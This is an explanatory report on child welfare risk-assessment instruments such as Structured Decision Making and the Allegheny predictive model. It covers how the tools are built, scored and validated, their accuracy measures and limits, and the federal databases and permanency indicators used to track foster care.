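# Risk-assessment algorithms in child welfare: from psychometric instruments to data collection and decision-making

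## How a child welfare case proceeds and how assessments are judged

Risk assessment in child welfare means using a standard method to estimate how likely a child is to suffer abuse or neglect. In the United States, this is done by child protective services (CPS), the public agency that receives and investigates reports of abuse or neglect. Some tools are forms on which a worker answers set questions about a family, and a scoring rule turns the answers into a category such as "high risk". Others are predictive risk models, which compute a score automatically from records the government already holds. Forms spread from the 1980s, and predictive models followed in the 2010s. Agencies adopted both in the hope that a family's treatment would depend less on which worker handled the case. People still disagree about whether the scores should be used this way.

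In federal fiscal year 2024, child welfare agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals (calls alleging maltreatment). They accepted 47.1% of these for a response and counted 532,228 children as victims. These federal figures are from *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), a post on Child Welfare Monitor, a blog critical of recent efforts to shrink CPS. In fiscal year 2025, 169,045 children entered foster care and 337,381 were in care at the end of the year, according to Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026).

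States that take federal grants under the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act must certify that they have procedures for screening reports, for "risk and safety assessment" and for prompt investigation, according to the policy manual of the Administration for Children and Families (ACF). That clause does not require a particular tool, and states and counties have chosen their own.

### From the first call to a finding

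A case begins with a call to a hotline. Anyone may call, but state law requires certain people to report suspected maltreatment. Child Trends found in *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* that professionals made over 70% of the referrals that agencies accepted in 2023. Police and school staff made more than half of those.

The worker who takes the call, the screener, decides whether the agency will investigate. Screening a referral in means sending it on for a response. Screeners screen a call out when it doesn't describe abuse or neglect as the state defines it, when it has too little information to act on, or when another agency should handle it. This is the earliest point at which a tool can be used. Structured Decision Making (SDM), a widely used family of child welfare tools, includes hotline questions on whether a call meets the legal threshold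 and how quickly someone should go out. Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have also seen a score computed by a predictive risk model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST).

An investigator then visits, within hours or days depending on the allegation and state law, and talks to the child, the parents and perhaps a doctor or teacher. Before leaving, the investigator must decide whether the child can stay at home. California's manual for SDM lists ten threats to check, nine with definitions and one marked "other". If none applies, the child is "safe". If any applies, the investigator tries to agree on a safety plan with the caregivers, which sets out in writing who will do what to keep the child from harm during the investigation. If they agree on a workable plan, the decision is "safe with plan". If no plan will work, the decision is "unsafe" and the child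 goes to live elsewhere. The form has no points total, so a single marked threat rules out "safe". Los Angeles County's child welfare department (DCFS) tells its staff that safety plans are voluntary and that they must never force one on a parent, but a parent who refuses may have the child placed elsewhere.

An investigation ends with a decision on whether to substantiate the report, which means formally finding that abuse or neglect occurred. The standard for substantiation varies by state and changes over time. New York recently raised its standard from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence", and Texas narrowed its definition of neglect. Child Welfare Monitor points out that New Jersey counted 1.2 victims per 1,000 children in 2024 and Maine 15.4, a gap that differences in parenting can hardly explain. The blog also cites research in which a hotline call predicted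 later calls, and children's later development, almost as well as a substantiated report did. Substantiation is therefore a doubtful measure of maltreatment, which is a problem for any tool designed to predict it. Some families never receive a finding. In 2024, about 14% of the children involved went through an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family's difficulties and offers services without ruling on what happened.

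After the finding, the agency decides whether to open a case, which means continuing services and supervision. SDM's risk assessment informs this decision. Under the California manual, the investigator completes the assessment within 30 days of the first visit and rates the family's risk as low, moderate, high or very high. If the child is safe, the recommendation is to close when the risk is low or moderate, and to refer the family to services or open a case when it is high or very high. If a safety threat remains, the recommendation is to open a case at any risk level.

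### From removal to a permanent home

Removal means taking a child out of the parents' care, usually by court order. In an emergency, a police officer or CPS worker can remove a child immediately, but the agency must then go to a juvenile or dependency court. A judge there rules on temporary custody, later hears evidence on whether maltreatment occurred (the adjudication), and decides at a disposition hearing whether the child stays with a parent. Washington's child welfare department, DCYF, tells parents that the adjudication takes place within 75 days of the agency's petition and the disposition hearing within 90. In California, a judge who removes a child must consider relatives first for placement, according to California Courts' guidance for caregivers.

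The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Bench Card*, a reference sheet for judges, matches SDM's instruments to court hearings: the safety assessment for temporary custody, the risk level at adjudication, an assessment of the family's strengths and needs at disposition, and reassessments at later reviews. At adjudication, a worker should be able to give the facts behind the risk items and tell the judge whether the scored level matched the worker's own impression.

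Once a child is in care, a caseworker arranges a placement with a relative or foster family, or in a group home or institution. In the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a worker rates each need or strength from 0 to 3, and some agencies use the ratings to compute a "level of need" that indicates what kind of placement the child requires. Agencies also track placement stability, or how rarely a child in care moves from one home or facility to another.

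The U.S. Code's *Title 42* sets deadlines once a child enters foster care. A court or an administrative panel must review each child's case at least every six months. Within 12 months of entry, and every year after that, a hearing must set a plan for permanency, meaning a lasting legal home through reunification with the parents, adoption or guardianship. Once a child has spent 15 of the most recent 22 months in care, the state must ask the court to end the parents' rights, with some exceptions. Child Trends reports that 48% of the children who left foster care in fiscal 2025 returned to their parents, 27% were adopted and 17% went to guardians, while 6% were emancipated without any of these outcomes.

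### Safety, risk and need

Safety refers to present danger. The Nebraska card defines harm as serious if it would call for medical or mental health attention or emergency services, and as imminent if one can reasonably expect it within the next week or month. Risk is the chance of harm later, over the next year or two. In North Carolina's Practice Notes, trainers compare a safety problem to a deer standing in the road 1,000 feet ahead, and a risk to a deer-crossing sign. Need is the help the child or family requires, such as treatment for depression or somewhere to live.

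A family can have a serious problem with safety, risk or needs without having one with the other two. A mother with several earlier reports and three small children may be rated very high risk when nothing in the home currently threatens anyone. An investigator may find a badly injured baby in a family with few of the usual risk factors. A teenager may need extensive psychiatric care but face no danger from the parents. The tools' rules reflect these differences. California's SDM manual reserves out-of-home care for households with unresolved safety threats, so a high risk level alone should not lead to removal. Under the Nebraska card, the agency stops once a child is safe, even if needs remain. But a score on file is easy to reuse, and agencies have repeatedly applied a tool built to assess one of the three to another.

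Descriptions of the SDM tool also differ on what "risk" means. A card for Nebraska judges says the tool estimates the probability that a child in the household "will be maltreated" in the next two years. The California manual more modestly describes the likelihood that the family will come to the attention of child protection again within 12 to 24 months. These are different events, since a family watched closely by neighbours and teachers will be reported more often than an unobserved family that behaves the same way. Both documents add that the result is not a prediction, by which they seem to mean that it describes a group. Families with these characteristics return to CPS more often than others, but the risk level does not show which of them will.

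### Measures of accuracy

Two of the tests used to judge assessments come from psychometrics, the study of measurement by standardised items. Reliability is the degree to which different workers rating the same family, or one worker rating it twice, reach the same result. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what it is meant to measure. For a risk tool, this means that the outcome it is meant to predict occurs more often among families with higher ratings. A tool can be reliable without being valid. If every worker rates every family "high", for example, the ratings agree completely but do not distinguish families at higher risk from those at lower risk.

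An example with invented numbers illustrates the other measures. Suppose screeners receive referrals on 10,000 children, and courts later remove 5% of them. That 5% is the base rate, the share of a population in which the outcome occurs. A tool flags some of the children as likely removals. Its sensitivity, the share of children with the outcome whom it flags, is 75%. Its specificity, the share of children without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged, is 80%.

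| | Removal follows | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 375 | 1,900 | 2,275 |
| No flag | 125 | 7,600 | 7,725 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out right: 375 out of 2,275, or about 16%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

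Here that is 0.0375 ÷ (0.0375 + 0.19). The 0.19 makes the result low because a modest error rate of one in five applies to 9,500 children, while the 75% success rate applies to only 500.

Eileen Munro, a British scholar of social work, has long argued that how often an instrument's flags are correct depends on how common the outcome is. The policy group Partners for Our Children repeats her example of an instrument with a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.74. At a base rate of 40%, the share of CPS referrals in which investigators found maltreatment, about 64% of its flags are correct. If the same instrument is used in a population with a base rate of 5%, the share falls to about 12%. So a tool that is good at predicting something common, such as another report, can be bad at predicting removal, and worse still at predicting a child's death.

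Two further measures apply to tools that give a range of scores. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and what happens, so about 20% of children with a score of 20% should go on to have the outcome. The AUC (area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off) is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Neither measure is sufficient alone. A model that assigned 5% to all 10,000 children in the example would be well calibrated on average but could not distinguish between them. The AUC does not take the base rate into account, so the yes-or-no flag in the example has a respectable AUC of 0.775 even though five out of six children it flags do not go on to have the outcome.

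The harm done by the 1,900 false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If a screener rereads the file, they take some hours of work. If an investigator visits the home, 1,900 children and their parents go through interviews, and perhaps a safety plan, with no removal at the end. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, stresses that errors in both directions have serious consequences, because a missed case can leave a child in danger and a false alarm can lead to the removal of a child who would have come to no harm. The example also includes 125 missed children, and lowering the cut-off to catch more of them would produce more false alarms.

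The tool may be useful to a busy screener, because removal follows for 16% of the flagged children and under 2% of the rest. A flag counted as wrong means only that no removal followed, and the child may still have been unsafe at home. The fair comparison is with what screeners do without the tool. At the national screen-in rate of 47%, an agency would already be investigating 4,700 of these referrals. If it replaced those decisions with the tool's 2,275 flags, it would investigate fewer families, but if it added the flags to them, it would investigate more. The tool's accuracy figures do not show which of these an agency will do.

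### Three uses of a score

Agencies use scores in three ways, and the measures above matter differently for each. One use is to describe a case as it stands on a given day, for example that a boy hardly sleeps or that a family has had two earlier investigations. For this use, it matters most that another worker would have recorded the same thing.

Tracking means comparing scores over time, for one child or across a whole caseload. The California clearinghouse CEBC, which reviews child welfare programmes, lists periodic reassessments among SDM's components, as a way to measure a family's progress and judge whether a case is ready to close. Managers also track scores, and Los Angeles County DCFS lists data for planning, evaluation and budgeting among the system's goals. A change in a score is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference two workers would produce by rating the same family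 at the same time.

Deciding means letting the score influence whether an investigator goes out, whether a case opens, where a child lives, and what the agency pays. Los Angeles tells its staff that SDM does not make decisions for them, but California's SDM software displays a recommended response, and workers must explain any departure from it, so agreeing is easier. Reliability is not enough for this use, and the positive predictive value and the consequences of each kind of error become especially important.

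The same information about a family is often used for several purposes. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at one agency, where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into algorithms at critical points in the process. In California, the risk level used to describe a family in its first month also guides whether a case opens and how often a worker should visit. If the children stay at home, workers later reassess the family using items from the same form to judge whether it has changed.

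## Scored checklists replace unaided judgement, from the 1980s

Until the 1980s, CPS workers usually judged a family's risk without a form, relying on training, experience and a supervisor's advice. *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services* (Baird, Wagner and colleagues, 2001) described agencies where decisions about children's safety varied greatly from one worker to the next, and where some of the resulting actions were "completely indefensible". It attributed this partly to working conditions. Workers made extremely hard decisions with little guidance or training, agencies rarely monitored what they did, and nobody had data on whether the programmes helped. Baird and Wagner worked for the National Council on Crime and Delinquency (NCCD), the non-profit that developed Structured Decision Making (SDM), so they had an interest in its adoption.

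Rising caseloads added to the pressure. The number of maltreated children in the United States rose from 1.4 million in 1986 to more than 2.8 million in 1993, according to figures cited in *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of Consensus-Based Risk Assessment* (Barber, Trocmé and colleagues, 2007). Agencies could not serve every family, and a risk rating gave them a way to choose which to help. Newspapers also covered the deaths of children whom agencies already knew about, and some of these cases ended in lawsuits. A completed form at least let an agency show a court or an inquiry that its worker had checked the same points as other workers.

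### Matrices and consensus-based instruments

Many early tools were matrices. A matrix lists risk factors, such as a parent's drinking or a child's age, and describes several degrees of severity for each, so that workers rate every family on the same points. Practitioners in Washington State wrote one of the most widely used, the Washington Risk Assessment Matrix. Matrices are consensus-based instruments, meaning that experts agree on the items and the worker makes the overall judgement.

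Ontario introduced a risk-assessment tool in 1998 that had workers rate 22 elements from 0 to 4, grouped under the caregiver, the child, the family, the family's response to intervention, and the history of abuse or neglect. No formula combined the ratings. The worker went through some summary questions and then chose an overall level from 1 ("no/low risk") to 5 ("high risk"). Two workers could agree on all 22 elements and still choose different levels if, for example, one gave more weight to the mother's drinking and the other to the grandmother's help.

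Ontario adapted the tool from New York State and did not retest its reliability or validity before using it. Around the same time, New York's evaluators built a short scored form from case files and found it outperformed the consensus-based tool then in use. Barber and colleagues, who recount this, add that the New York report omitted its sample size and statistical analysis, which makes its result hard to assess.

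### How researchers build an actuarial form

An actuarial instrument replaces the worker's overall judgement with a total score. Its makers start with a sample of past cases in which someone recorded the family's characteristics at the time. Baird (1997), in *Child Abuse and Neglect*, reports that researchers studied 2,000 families for Michigan's form, which other states later borrowed.

They then look up what happened to each family over a fixed period, often 18 months or two years. The outcome may be a new report, a new investigation, a substantiated finding or a placement in care. This choice matters because they can only design the form to recognise families who had the recorded outcome.

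Next they test each characteristic against the outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 families had a new report. Of the 300 families with a child under two, 90 had one, and of the other 700, 110 did. The phi coefficient measures the link between two yes-or-no facts, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match:

phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of families with an infant and a new report (90), b those with an infant and no report (210), c those with a report but no infant (110), and d those with neither (590). This gives 30,000 ÷ 183,303, or about 0.16. The link is real but weak, since 70% of the families with infants had no new report. Most items on these forms have similarly weak links, and the makers keep several that each add a little.

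They then assign points, usually small whole numbers that a worker can add by hand, and set cut-offs for the risk levels. NCCD's criterion is that the share of families with each of several outcomes should rise clearly from one level to the next. Forms in the SDM family score neglect and abuse separately because the two have different predictors.

The last step is to test the form on new cases. Some patterns in any sample arise by chance, so a form fitted to that sample will look more accurate there than elsewhere. Researchers tested the Michigan form on a further 1,000 families. Agencies that borrow a form also need to test it on their own population, but they don't always do so before using it. Minnesota began using Michigan's form in 1999, had it in every county by the end of 2003, and validated it on Minnesota families in 2006.

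### One family, scored

The *SDM Risk Assessment Policy & Procedures Manual* (2025), written for North Carolina by Evident Change (formerly NCCD), contains a complete 12-item form. Each answer adds −1, 0 or 1 to the neglect score, the abuse score or both.

In an invented example, a neighbour reports that a mother left her seven-year-old in charge of her one-year-old for an evening. CPS assessed the family once before, eight months ago, and closed the case without providing services. The flat is safe and there is food. The mother's drinking has affected the children's care for some months, and she tells the worker that her own parents neglected her.

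| Item | Answer | Neglect | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier CPS assessments | One | 0 | 0 |
| 2. How recent | Within the last year | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Earlier CPS services | None | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Injury from maltreatment, or substantiated physical abuse | None | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Current allegation | Neglect | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Children in the home | Two | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Children's ages | One under two, one aged seven | 1 | 0 |
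| 8. Children's health, behaviour or disability | Nothing to note | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Housing, food and clothing | Adequate | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Domestic violence | None | 0 | 0 |
| 11. Caretaker abused or neglected as a child | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 12. Alcohol or drug use affecting the family | Within the last 12 months | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 1 |

A neglect score of 1 or less is low risk, 2 to 4 is moderate, and 5 or more is high. For abuse, 0 or less is low, 1 to 3 is moderate, and 4 or more is high. This family is high on neglect and moderate on abuse. Its scored risk level is the higher of the two, so it is high.

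The family is exactly at the cut-off, so small changes could lower its risk level. If the mother had not mentioned her childhood, the scores would be 4 and 0, and the level moderate. If nobody had reported the family eight months ago, item 1 would score −1 on both scales and item 2 would score 0. The scores would then be 3 and 0, and the level again moderate, although the mother's behaviour was the same. An item scores 0 when the worker can't find out the answer, so missing information tends to lower the result.

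The worker then considers overrides. In North Carolina, four circumstances raise any family's risk level to high: sexual abuse where the alleged perpetrator is likely to have access to the child, a non-accidental injury to a child aged three or under or to a vulnerable child, a serious non-accidental injury needing medical treatment, and a current or past death of a child from abuse or neglect. These policy overrides are based more on what the agency will not accept than on statistics. The worker may also make a discretionary override, moving the level up or down by one step, with a reason and a supervisor's approval. In California, a discretionary override can only raise the level by one step, and a policy override raises it to very high, the top of four levels.

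If California's guide applied here and the children were safe, the mother's remark about her childhood would determine whether the family was rated high risk, which calls for a referral or an open case, or moderate risk, which calls for closing the case. California accepts some explanations for not opening a high-risk case, for example that the family declined voluntary services and the agency will not go to court.

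### Tests of judgement against scores

Forms were supposed to make workers agree, and researchers tested this by giving the same case to several people. In the best-known study, by Baird and colleagues in the 1990s, 12 readers, three from each of four sites, rated 80 anonymised case files. Each site's team rated files from the other sites. Each reader had trained in one of three tools, either the Michigan actuarial form or one of two consensus-based tools, the Washington matrix and the California Family Assessment Factor Analysis. Ratings varied a good deal on all three, but Baird reported that readers using the Michigan form were consistent on a high percentage of cases, while agreement on the other two was well below an adequate level.

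Barber and colleagues, however, cite a study of New Jersey's consensus-based matrix with reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.90, and one of an actuarial form with a median kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.66 on 63 files. The files and perhaps the measures differed, so the figures don't rank the two tools, but they show that a consensus-based form can produce agreement. Agreement also depends on the mix of cases, because a very dangerous home is easy to tell from a safe one. Barber and colleagues drew the 132 files for their own reliability test in equal numbers from low, medium and high ratings. All these tests used written files, so they measured whether readers drew the same conclusion from the same notes, not whether two workers visiting the same home would notice the same things.

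Baird and Wagner (2000), in *Relative Validity of Actuarial--and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems*, compared one actuarial form with two consensus-based tools. Readers sorted 1,400 cases from four states into low, medium and high risk, and the researchers then counted new investigations and substantiations over 18 months. The actuarial form separated the groups substantially better, but the researchers belonged to the organisation that developed it. The result is consistent with research reviewed by van der Put, Hermanns and colleagues (2016) in *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems*, which showed that actuarial instruments beat unaided judgement and consensus-based tools in child welfare, criminal justice, forensic mental health and clinical psychology. They think the main reason is that a fixed rule combines the same answers in the same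 way every time. The advantage is smaller over "structured clinical judgement", in which a professional makes the final decision using research-backed items. Some studies found actuarial methods better than this approach at predicting violence, and others found the two equally good.

The outcome rates give a better idea of what the forms can do. NCCD's *SDM Family Risk Assessment Supplemental Item Study* (2017) followed 8,307 Minnesota families for 18 months after an assessment or investigation in 2013. These are its results for the neglect scale:

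| Neglect risk level | Families | New report of neglect | New investigation for neglect | New finding of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,808 | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | 4,604 | 18.8% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| High | 1,895 | 31.6% | 13.9% | 9.1% |

Every outcome became more common as the risk level rose, and a later finding of neglect was nine times as common in the high group as in the low one. The high group made up 23% of the families and accounted for about half of all later findings, so the levels could help an agency decide where to send limited help. But only about 172 of the 1,895 high-risk families had a later finding. As a forecast about one family, "high risk" was wrong nine times out of ten on this outcome and about two times out of three on new reports.

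Older studies reported sharper differences. In a 1988 evaluation of Alaska's form, further abuse occurred in 83% of the very high-risk abuse cases in which the child stayed at home, compared with 3.3% of the very low-risk ones. On Minnesota's abuse scale, the rate of new abuse reports rose much less, from 8.4% at low risk to 24.9% at high risk. The populations, periods and outcome definitions differed, so an agency can't assume that one state's figures will hold in another.

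A prospective study tested the California form in real use on 7,685 reports in five counties and followed the families for two years. Van der Put and colleagues report that the form predicted later substantiated maltreatment with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

That test also compared workers' judgement with the score in the 114 cases (1.5% of the total) where workers overrode the form. In these cases the scores still predicted later maltreatment better than chance, but the workers' own ratings did not. This counts against the idea that experienced workers know when a score is wrong. The evidence is thin, though, because the cases were few and unusual, involving only families about whom a worker felt strongly enough to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. The rules also allowed only upward changes, so the test didn't show how well workers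 could spot families whose scores were too high.

In the Dutch test, family coaches and nurses in Rotterdam completed the California form between 2009 and 2011 for 491 families who had been referred for help with parenting or a child's development. Most of these families had no earlier maltreatment report, although NCCD had designed the form for families who already had one. The researchers counted all reports, verified or not, to the Dutch child abuse centre over the next six months. The AUC was 0.693, slightly better than in California, but about half of the individual items had no link with later reports.

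The team then dropped the items that did not help, added some new ones and changed the scoring to a classification tree, a method that repeatedly splits the sample on whichever item best separates the families. The AUC rose to 0.795. Some of the gain probably comes from choosing the items and measuring the result on the same 491 families, and van der Put and colleagues asked for a test on new data. They also found that they could leave out items that professionals find hard to judge, such as a parent's own history of abuse, without losing accuracy. In the North Carolina example above, that item decided whether the rating was moderate or high.

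### Objections and the developers' replies

A form of this kind predicts new contact with the agency, so the gap between reported and actual maltreatment affects its predictions. The Dutch researchers estimate that 34 children per 1,000 in their country are maltreated based on official reports, and 99 per 1,000 based on what people say themselves. If two thirds of maltreatment never reaches the authorities, a form built from reports mostly reflects families whom someone is watching. It also counts earlier reports as risk factors, so a family that has been reported once scores higher the next time. In the Minnesota sample, 34.4% of American Indian families had a new report within 18 months, against 25.5% of white families, and 8.4% against 4.5% had a new finding of maltreatment. These gaps may reflect real differences in hardship, in how closely people watch the families, or both, and the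 form can't separate the two.

The developers have responded partly by checking each form for fairness between groups. In Minnesota, the agency wanted "high risk" to mean the same thing whatever the child's ethnicity, and NCCD compared outcome rates at each risk level across groups. This is a proper test of calibration, but it relies on the same reports and findings to measure outcomes. If neighbours and teachers report one group more readily, a form can pass the test and still reproduce that difference.

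The stated meaning of the risk scores has also narrowed. An earlier version of California's manual, which Child Welfare Information Gateway quotes in *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases*, described families with various "probabilities of future abuse or neglect". The current wording covers only renewed contact with CPS. This is more accurate, but a worker who sees "very high risk" on a screen may not remember the distinction.

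Critics also object that a dozen items can't describe a family. The North Carolina form has no item for a reliable grandmother, a parent who has started treatment, or a father who has just moved out. Some individual items also look odd. A household gets a point on the abuse score if the mother's partner beat her within the past year, even though she was the victim. The developers can reply that the items don't assign blame and that the score estimates the risk to the children, which her partner's violence does affect. They also don't offer the form as a full description of the family. In SDM, the worker checks for immediate danger on a separate safety assessment and can override the risk score. The Dutch results suggest that adding more items would not necessarily make the score more accurate.

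Some of the ratings depend on judgement. Workers can count earlier assessments from records, but they have to decide whether someone's drinking "impacts family functioning" or whether a housing problem is one the family can't easily solve. In North Carolina, a worker can mark a child as having mental health needs without a diagnosis. California's workers complete the risk form after they have reached a conclusion on the allegation, by which time many will have a view about whether the family needs a case. A worker who wants a certain risk level can often reach it by adjusting an answer. It is hard to tell from agency records how often this happens, because a form with adjusted answers looks like any other. The very low rate of overrides in California could mean that workers agreed with the scores, or that they found it easier to change an answer than to write a justification.

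Barber and colleagues report the complaint that agencies use risk assessments for decisions on which nobody has validated them, such as whether to remove a child or how much help to provide. SDM's rules reserve removal for unresolved safety threats, but they do use the risk level to set how often a worker must visit. A study showing that high-risk families return more often does not show that they benefit from more visits. The tests described here measured how well forms sort families, but none compared outcomes for children in offices that used a form with outcomes in offices that did not.

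The follow-up data have a related weakness. Minnesota's sample left out 337 families whose children were all in care for the whole period, since those parents had no chance to maltreat them again at home. It also left out 1,054 families without a risk assessment. Many of the remaining high-risk families presumably received services. Good services would reduce later maltreatment and make the form look less accurate than it is. Extra visits could make it look more accurate, because workers who see a family more often find more to report.

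NCCD responds to the high rate of false alarms by saying that the form classifies families and can't be expected to yield "infallible predictions for individual families". Baird and Wagner had argued earlier that rare outcomes are inherently difficult to predict, and that a tool should instead be judged on whether its groups have different rates of the outcome. This is a reasonable standard for deciding which hundred families an agency should offer help to first, but it is less reassuring for an individual family, whose treatment depends on the group's average.

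Independent evidence remains limited. Barber and colleagues found in 2007 that most instruments in use had doubtful reliability or validity, or had never been tested, and that the factors in such instruments explained less than a third of the variation in whether maltreatment recurred. *Safeguarding Children Subjected to Violence in the Family*, a 2022 review, found that some studies still supported structured tools such as the California form while others did not, and that there was no consensus on which instrument to use. When Maine legislators asked their child welfare department that year for the evidence behind SDM, Maine DHHS's *DHHS/OCFS Responses to Questions posed by the GOC and HHS Committee* (2022) referred them to the California clearinghouse.

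### SDM in 2025 and 2026

SDM remains in wide use. Evident Change's *SDM Combined Assessments Procedure Manual* (2026), which Arkansas's child welfare agency issued in May, covers the life of a case: safety assessment, risk assessment, family case plan, risk reassessment and reunification assessment. Its goals are to reduce repeat maltreatment and CPS involvement and to speed up permanency. Arkansas state police investigators share the work, beginning the safety assessment and handing it to the child welfare agency as soon as they identify a threat. Evident Change writes in the manual that the risk assessment "accurately classifies families", a stronger claim than an AUC of 0.63 would support.

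The forms also changed in the 2020s. *SDM Version 3.5 Pending Updates* (2023) describes statewide workgroups on California's version 3.5 with state officials, tribal representatives, trainers and county staff. Evident Change, which published the document, planned to put the new version into the state's software in January 2024, and Los Angeles County has since rewritten its policy to match. California's workers also answer unscored questions, which researchers can test as possible new items when they revalidate the form every five to seven years. Minnesota tried out new items in the same way. After reviewing child deaths, it had workers record whether a father, stepfather, boyfriend or male roommate looked after a child under three alone, and whether he had a job.

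Evident Change's *New Hampshire Child Welfare SDM Participatory Risk Validation Study* (2022) describes how the state's agency invited stakeholders, not only statisticians, to take part in the validation. Their participation can't supply a better outcome measure than the agency's own records. The tools have also spread beyond the United States. NCCD's *Initial Risk Assessment for Abuse and Neglect Policy and Procedures Manual* (2021) is for South Australia's Department for Child Protection.

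Local versions have diverged. California's form, as its developers wrote it in 1998, had ten items on each scale and sorted families into four risk levels. Minnesota's 2017 form had 12 items for neglect, 13 for abuse and three risk levels. North Carolina's 2025 form uses the same 12 items for both scales, also has three levels, and lets a worker lower the result. The same family can therefore receive different risk levels in different states, and a validation study of one state's form is only indirect evidence about another's.

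## State databases and the tracking of placement stability and permanency, from the 1990s

To test a risk form, researchers have to learn what happened to thousands of families after a worker scored them. When agencies kept paper files, someone had to read through them. From the mid-1990s, states used federal money to move their files into computer systems. Officials could then count caseworkers' answers about individual families across a whole state. They could also follow children over time, and they mostly tracked how often children in care moved and how soon they reached a permanent home.

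### The state systems and the national collections

In 1995, the federal government launched the Statewide Automated Child Welfare Information System (SACWIS), which funded software for managing cases. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, explain that states with such a system also had to report to two national collections. The Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System (AFCARS) covers children in care and those adopted from it, and the National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) covers reports of maltreatment.

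ACF's *Comprehensive Child Welfare Information System* (2016), a federal regulation known as CCWIS, replaced SACWIS and now governs how states claim federal money for their child welfare software. Saxena and Guha point out that CCWIS also supports two-way data exchange with courts, schools and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A child's file can therefore contain information that no child welfare worker collected.

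States send AFCARS files every six months and NCANDS files every year. This is roughly what they contain:

| Step in the case | What the agency records | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Report and investigation | Date of the report, date of the incident if known, child's age and sex, finding | NCANDS |
| Entry into care | Date of removal, circumstances, age, race, permanency plan, first living arrangement | AFCARS |
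| Time in care | Current plan, type of home and whether it has a licence, number of placements, whether a court has ended the parents' rights | AFCARS |
| Exit | Date, reason, last living arrangement, and an adopted child's relationship to the new parent | AFCARS |

The entries are mostly categories. Of the 175,008 children who entered care in fiscal 2025, the recorded circumstances included neglect for 55%, a caretaker's drug use for 29%, physical abuse for 13% and inadequate housing for 10%, according to the Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard*. A child can have several of these. The record doesn't show how serious the drug use was, or whether the child gets on with the foster parents. Wilson, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *How Current Data Can Help Us Measure Progress* that existing data often can't show whether a placement fits the child.

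Even the totals depend on what states report. The number of children entering care rose by about 2,400 in fiscal 2025, but the Children's Bureau attributes the increase to Washington State, which had not previously sent data in the current format. The total for a past year can also change between releases. For fiscal 2024, the advocacy group NCCPR (2025) quoted 170,993 entries, while the Bureau's 2026 release gives 172,600 and includes Wyoming, which the earlier figure left out. NCCPR, which is critical of removals, refers only to "known entries" because parents sometimes give up custody under pressure in arrangements that agencies never report, which it calls "hidden foster care". For example, a child who goes to live with an aunt under a safety plan may never appear in AFCARS.

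### The Adoption and Safe Families Act and the federal reviews

Congress passed the Adoption and Safe Families Act in 1997 partly to shorten stays in foster care. Its stated purpose, in the U.S. Code (2011), was timely decisions on whether children could safely go home or should move to an adoptive home or another permanent family. The Act created the rule on ending parents' rights after a child has spent 15 of 22 months in care. An earlier House bill would have set the limit at 18 of 24 months and applied it only to children under ten.

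Suppose a girl enters care in January, goes home after eight months and returns to care four months later. After seven more months she has spent 15 of the past 19 months in care, so the agency must file a petition to end her parents' rights or use an exception. ASPE (2021), a research office in the federal health department, lists three exceptions: the child lives with a relative, the agency hasn't delivered the services meant to resolve the family's problems, or the agency documents a "compelling reason" why the petition would not be in the child's interests. ACF does not let states exempt whole groups of children, but an agency can rely on a compelling reason without a court ruling on it. To comply, the agency has to know how long each child has been in care, and a database can list every child approaching the limit.

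ACF has also reviewed the states' child welfare agencies in rounds since 2001. Reviewers assess seven outcomes for children and families and seven "systemic factors", such as staff training. A state that falls short must carry out an improvement plan and can lose federal money. No state has passed on all 14, according to ACF's *Child and Family Services Review Technical Bulletin #14* (2025). States met an average of 5.4 in the first round and 2.8 in the third. ACF finds these results hard to reconcile with the improvements many people believe they have seen in practice, and it questions whether the reviews measure performance accurately. Because almost every state fails, the results also do little to distinguish good agencies from bad ones.

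### The federal measures

The reviews use indicators that ACF computes from AFCARS and NCANDS. The definitions below come from ACF's *CFSR Round 4 Statewide Data Indicators Data Dictionary* (2022), and the national figures from ACF's *CFSR Round 4 Statewide Data Indicators Workbook* (2026).

| Measure | Children included | Result counted | National figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanency, new entrants | Those who enter care in a 12-month period | Exit to permanency within 12 months of entry | 35.2% |
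| Permanency, 12 to 23 months | Those already in care for that long on the first day of the period | Exit to permanency in the next 12 months | 43.8% |
| Permanency, 24 months or more | Those already in care for that long on the first day | Exit to permanency in the next 12 months | 37.3% |
| Re-entry | Those who leave to parents, relatives or guardians in a 12-month period | Return to care within 12 months | 5.6% |
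| Placement stability | Those who enter care in a 12-month period | Moves per 1,000 days in care | 4.48 |

ACF set the national figures using data from October 2018 to September 2021, so they are a benchmark rather than the latest average. Permanency here also includes going to live with a relative, but a young person who turns 18 in care counts as leaving without it.

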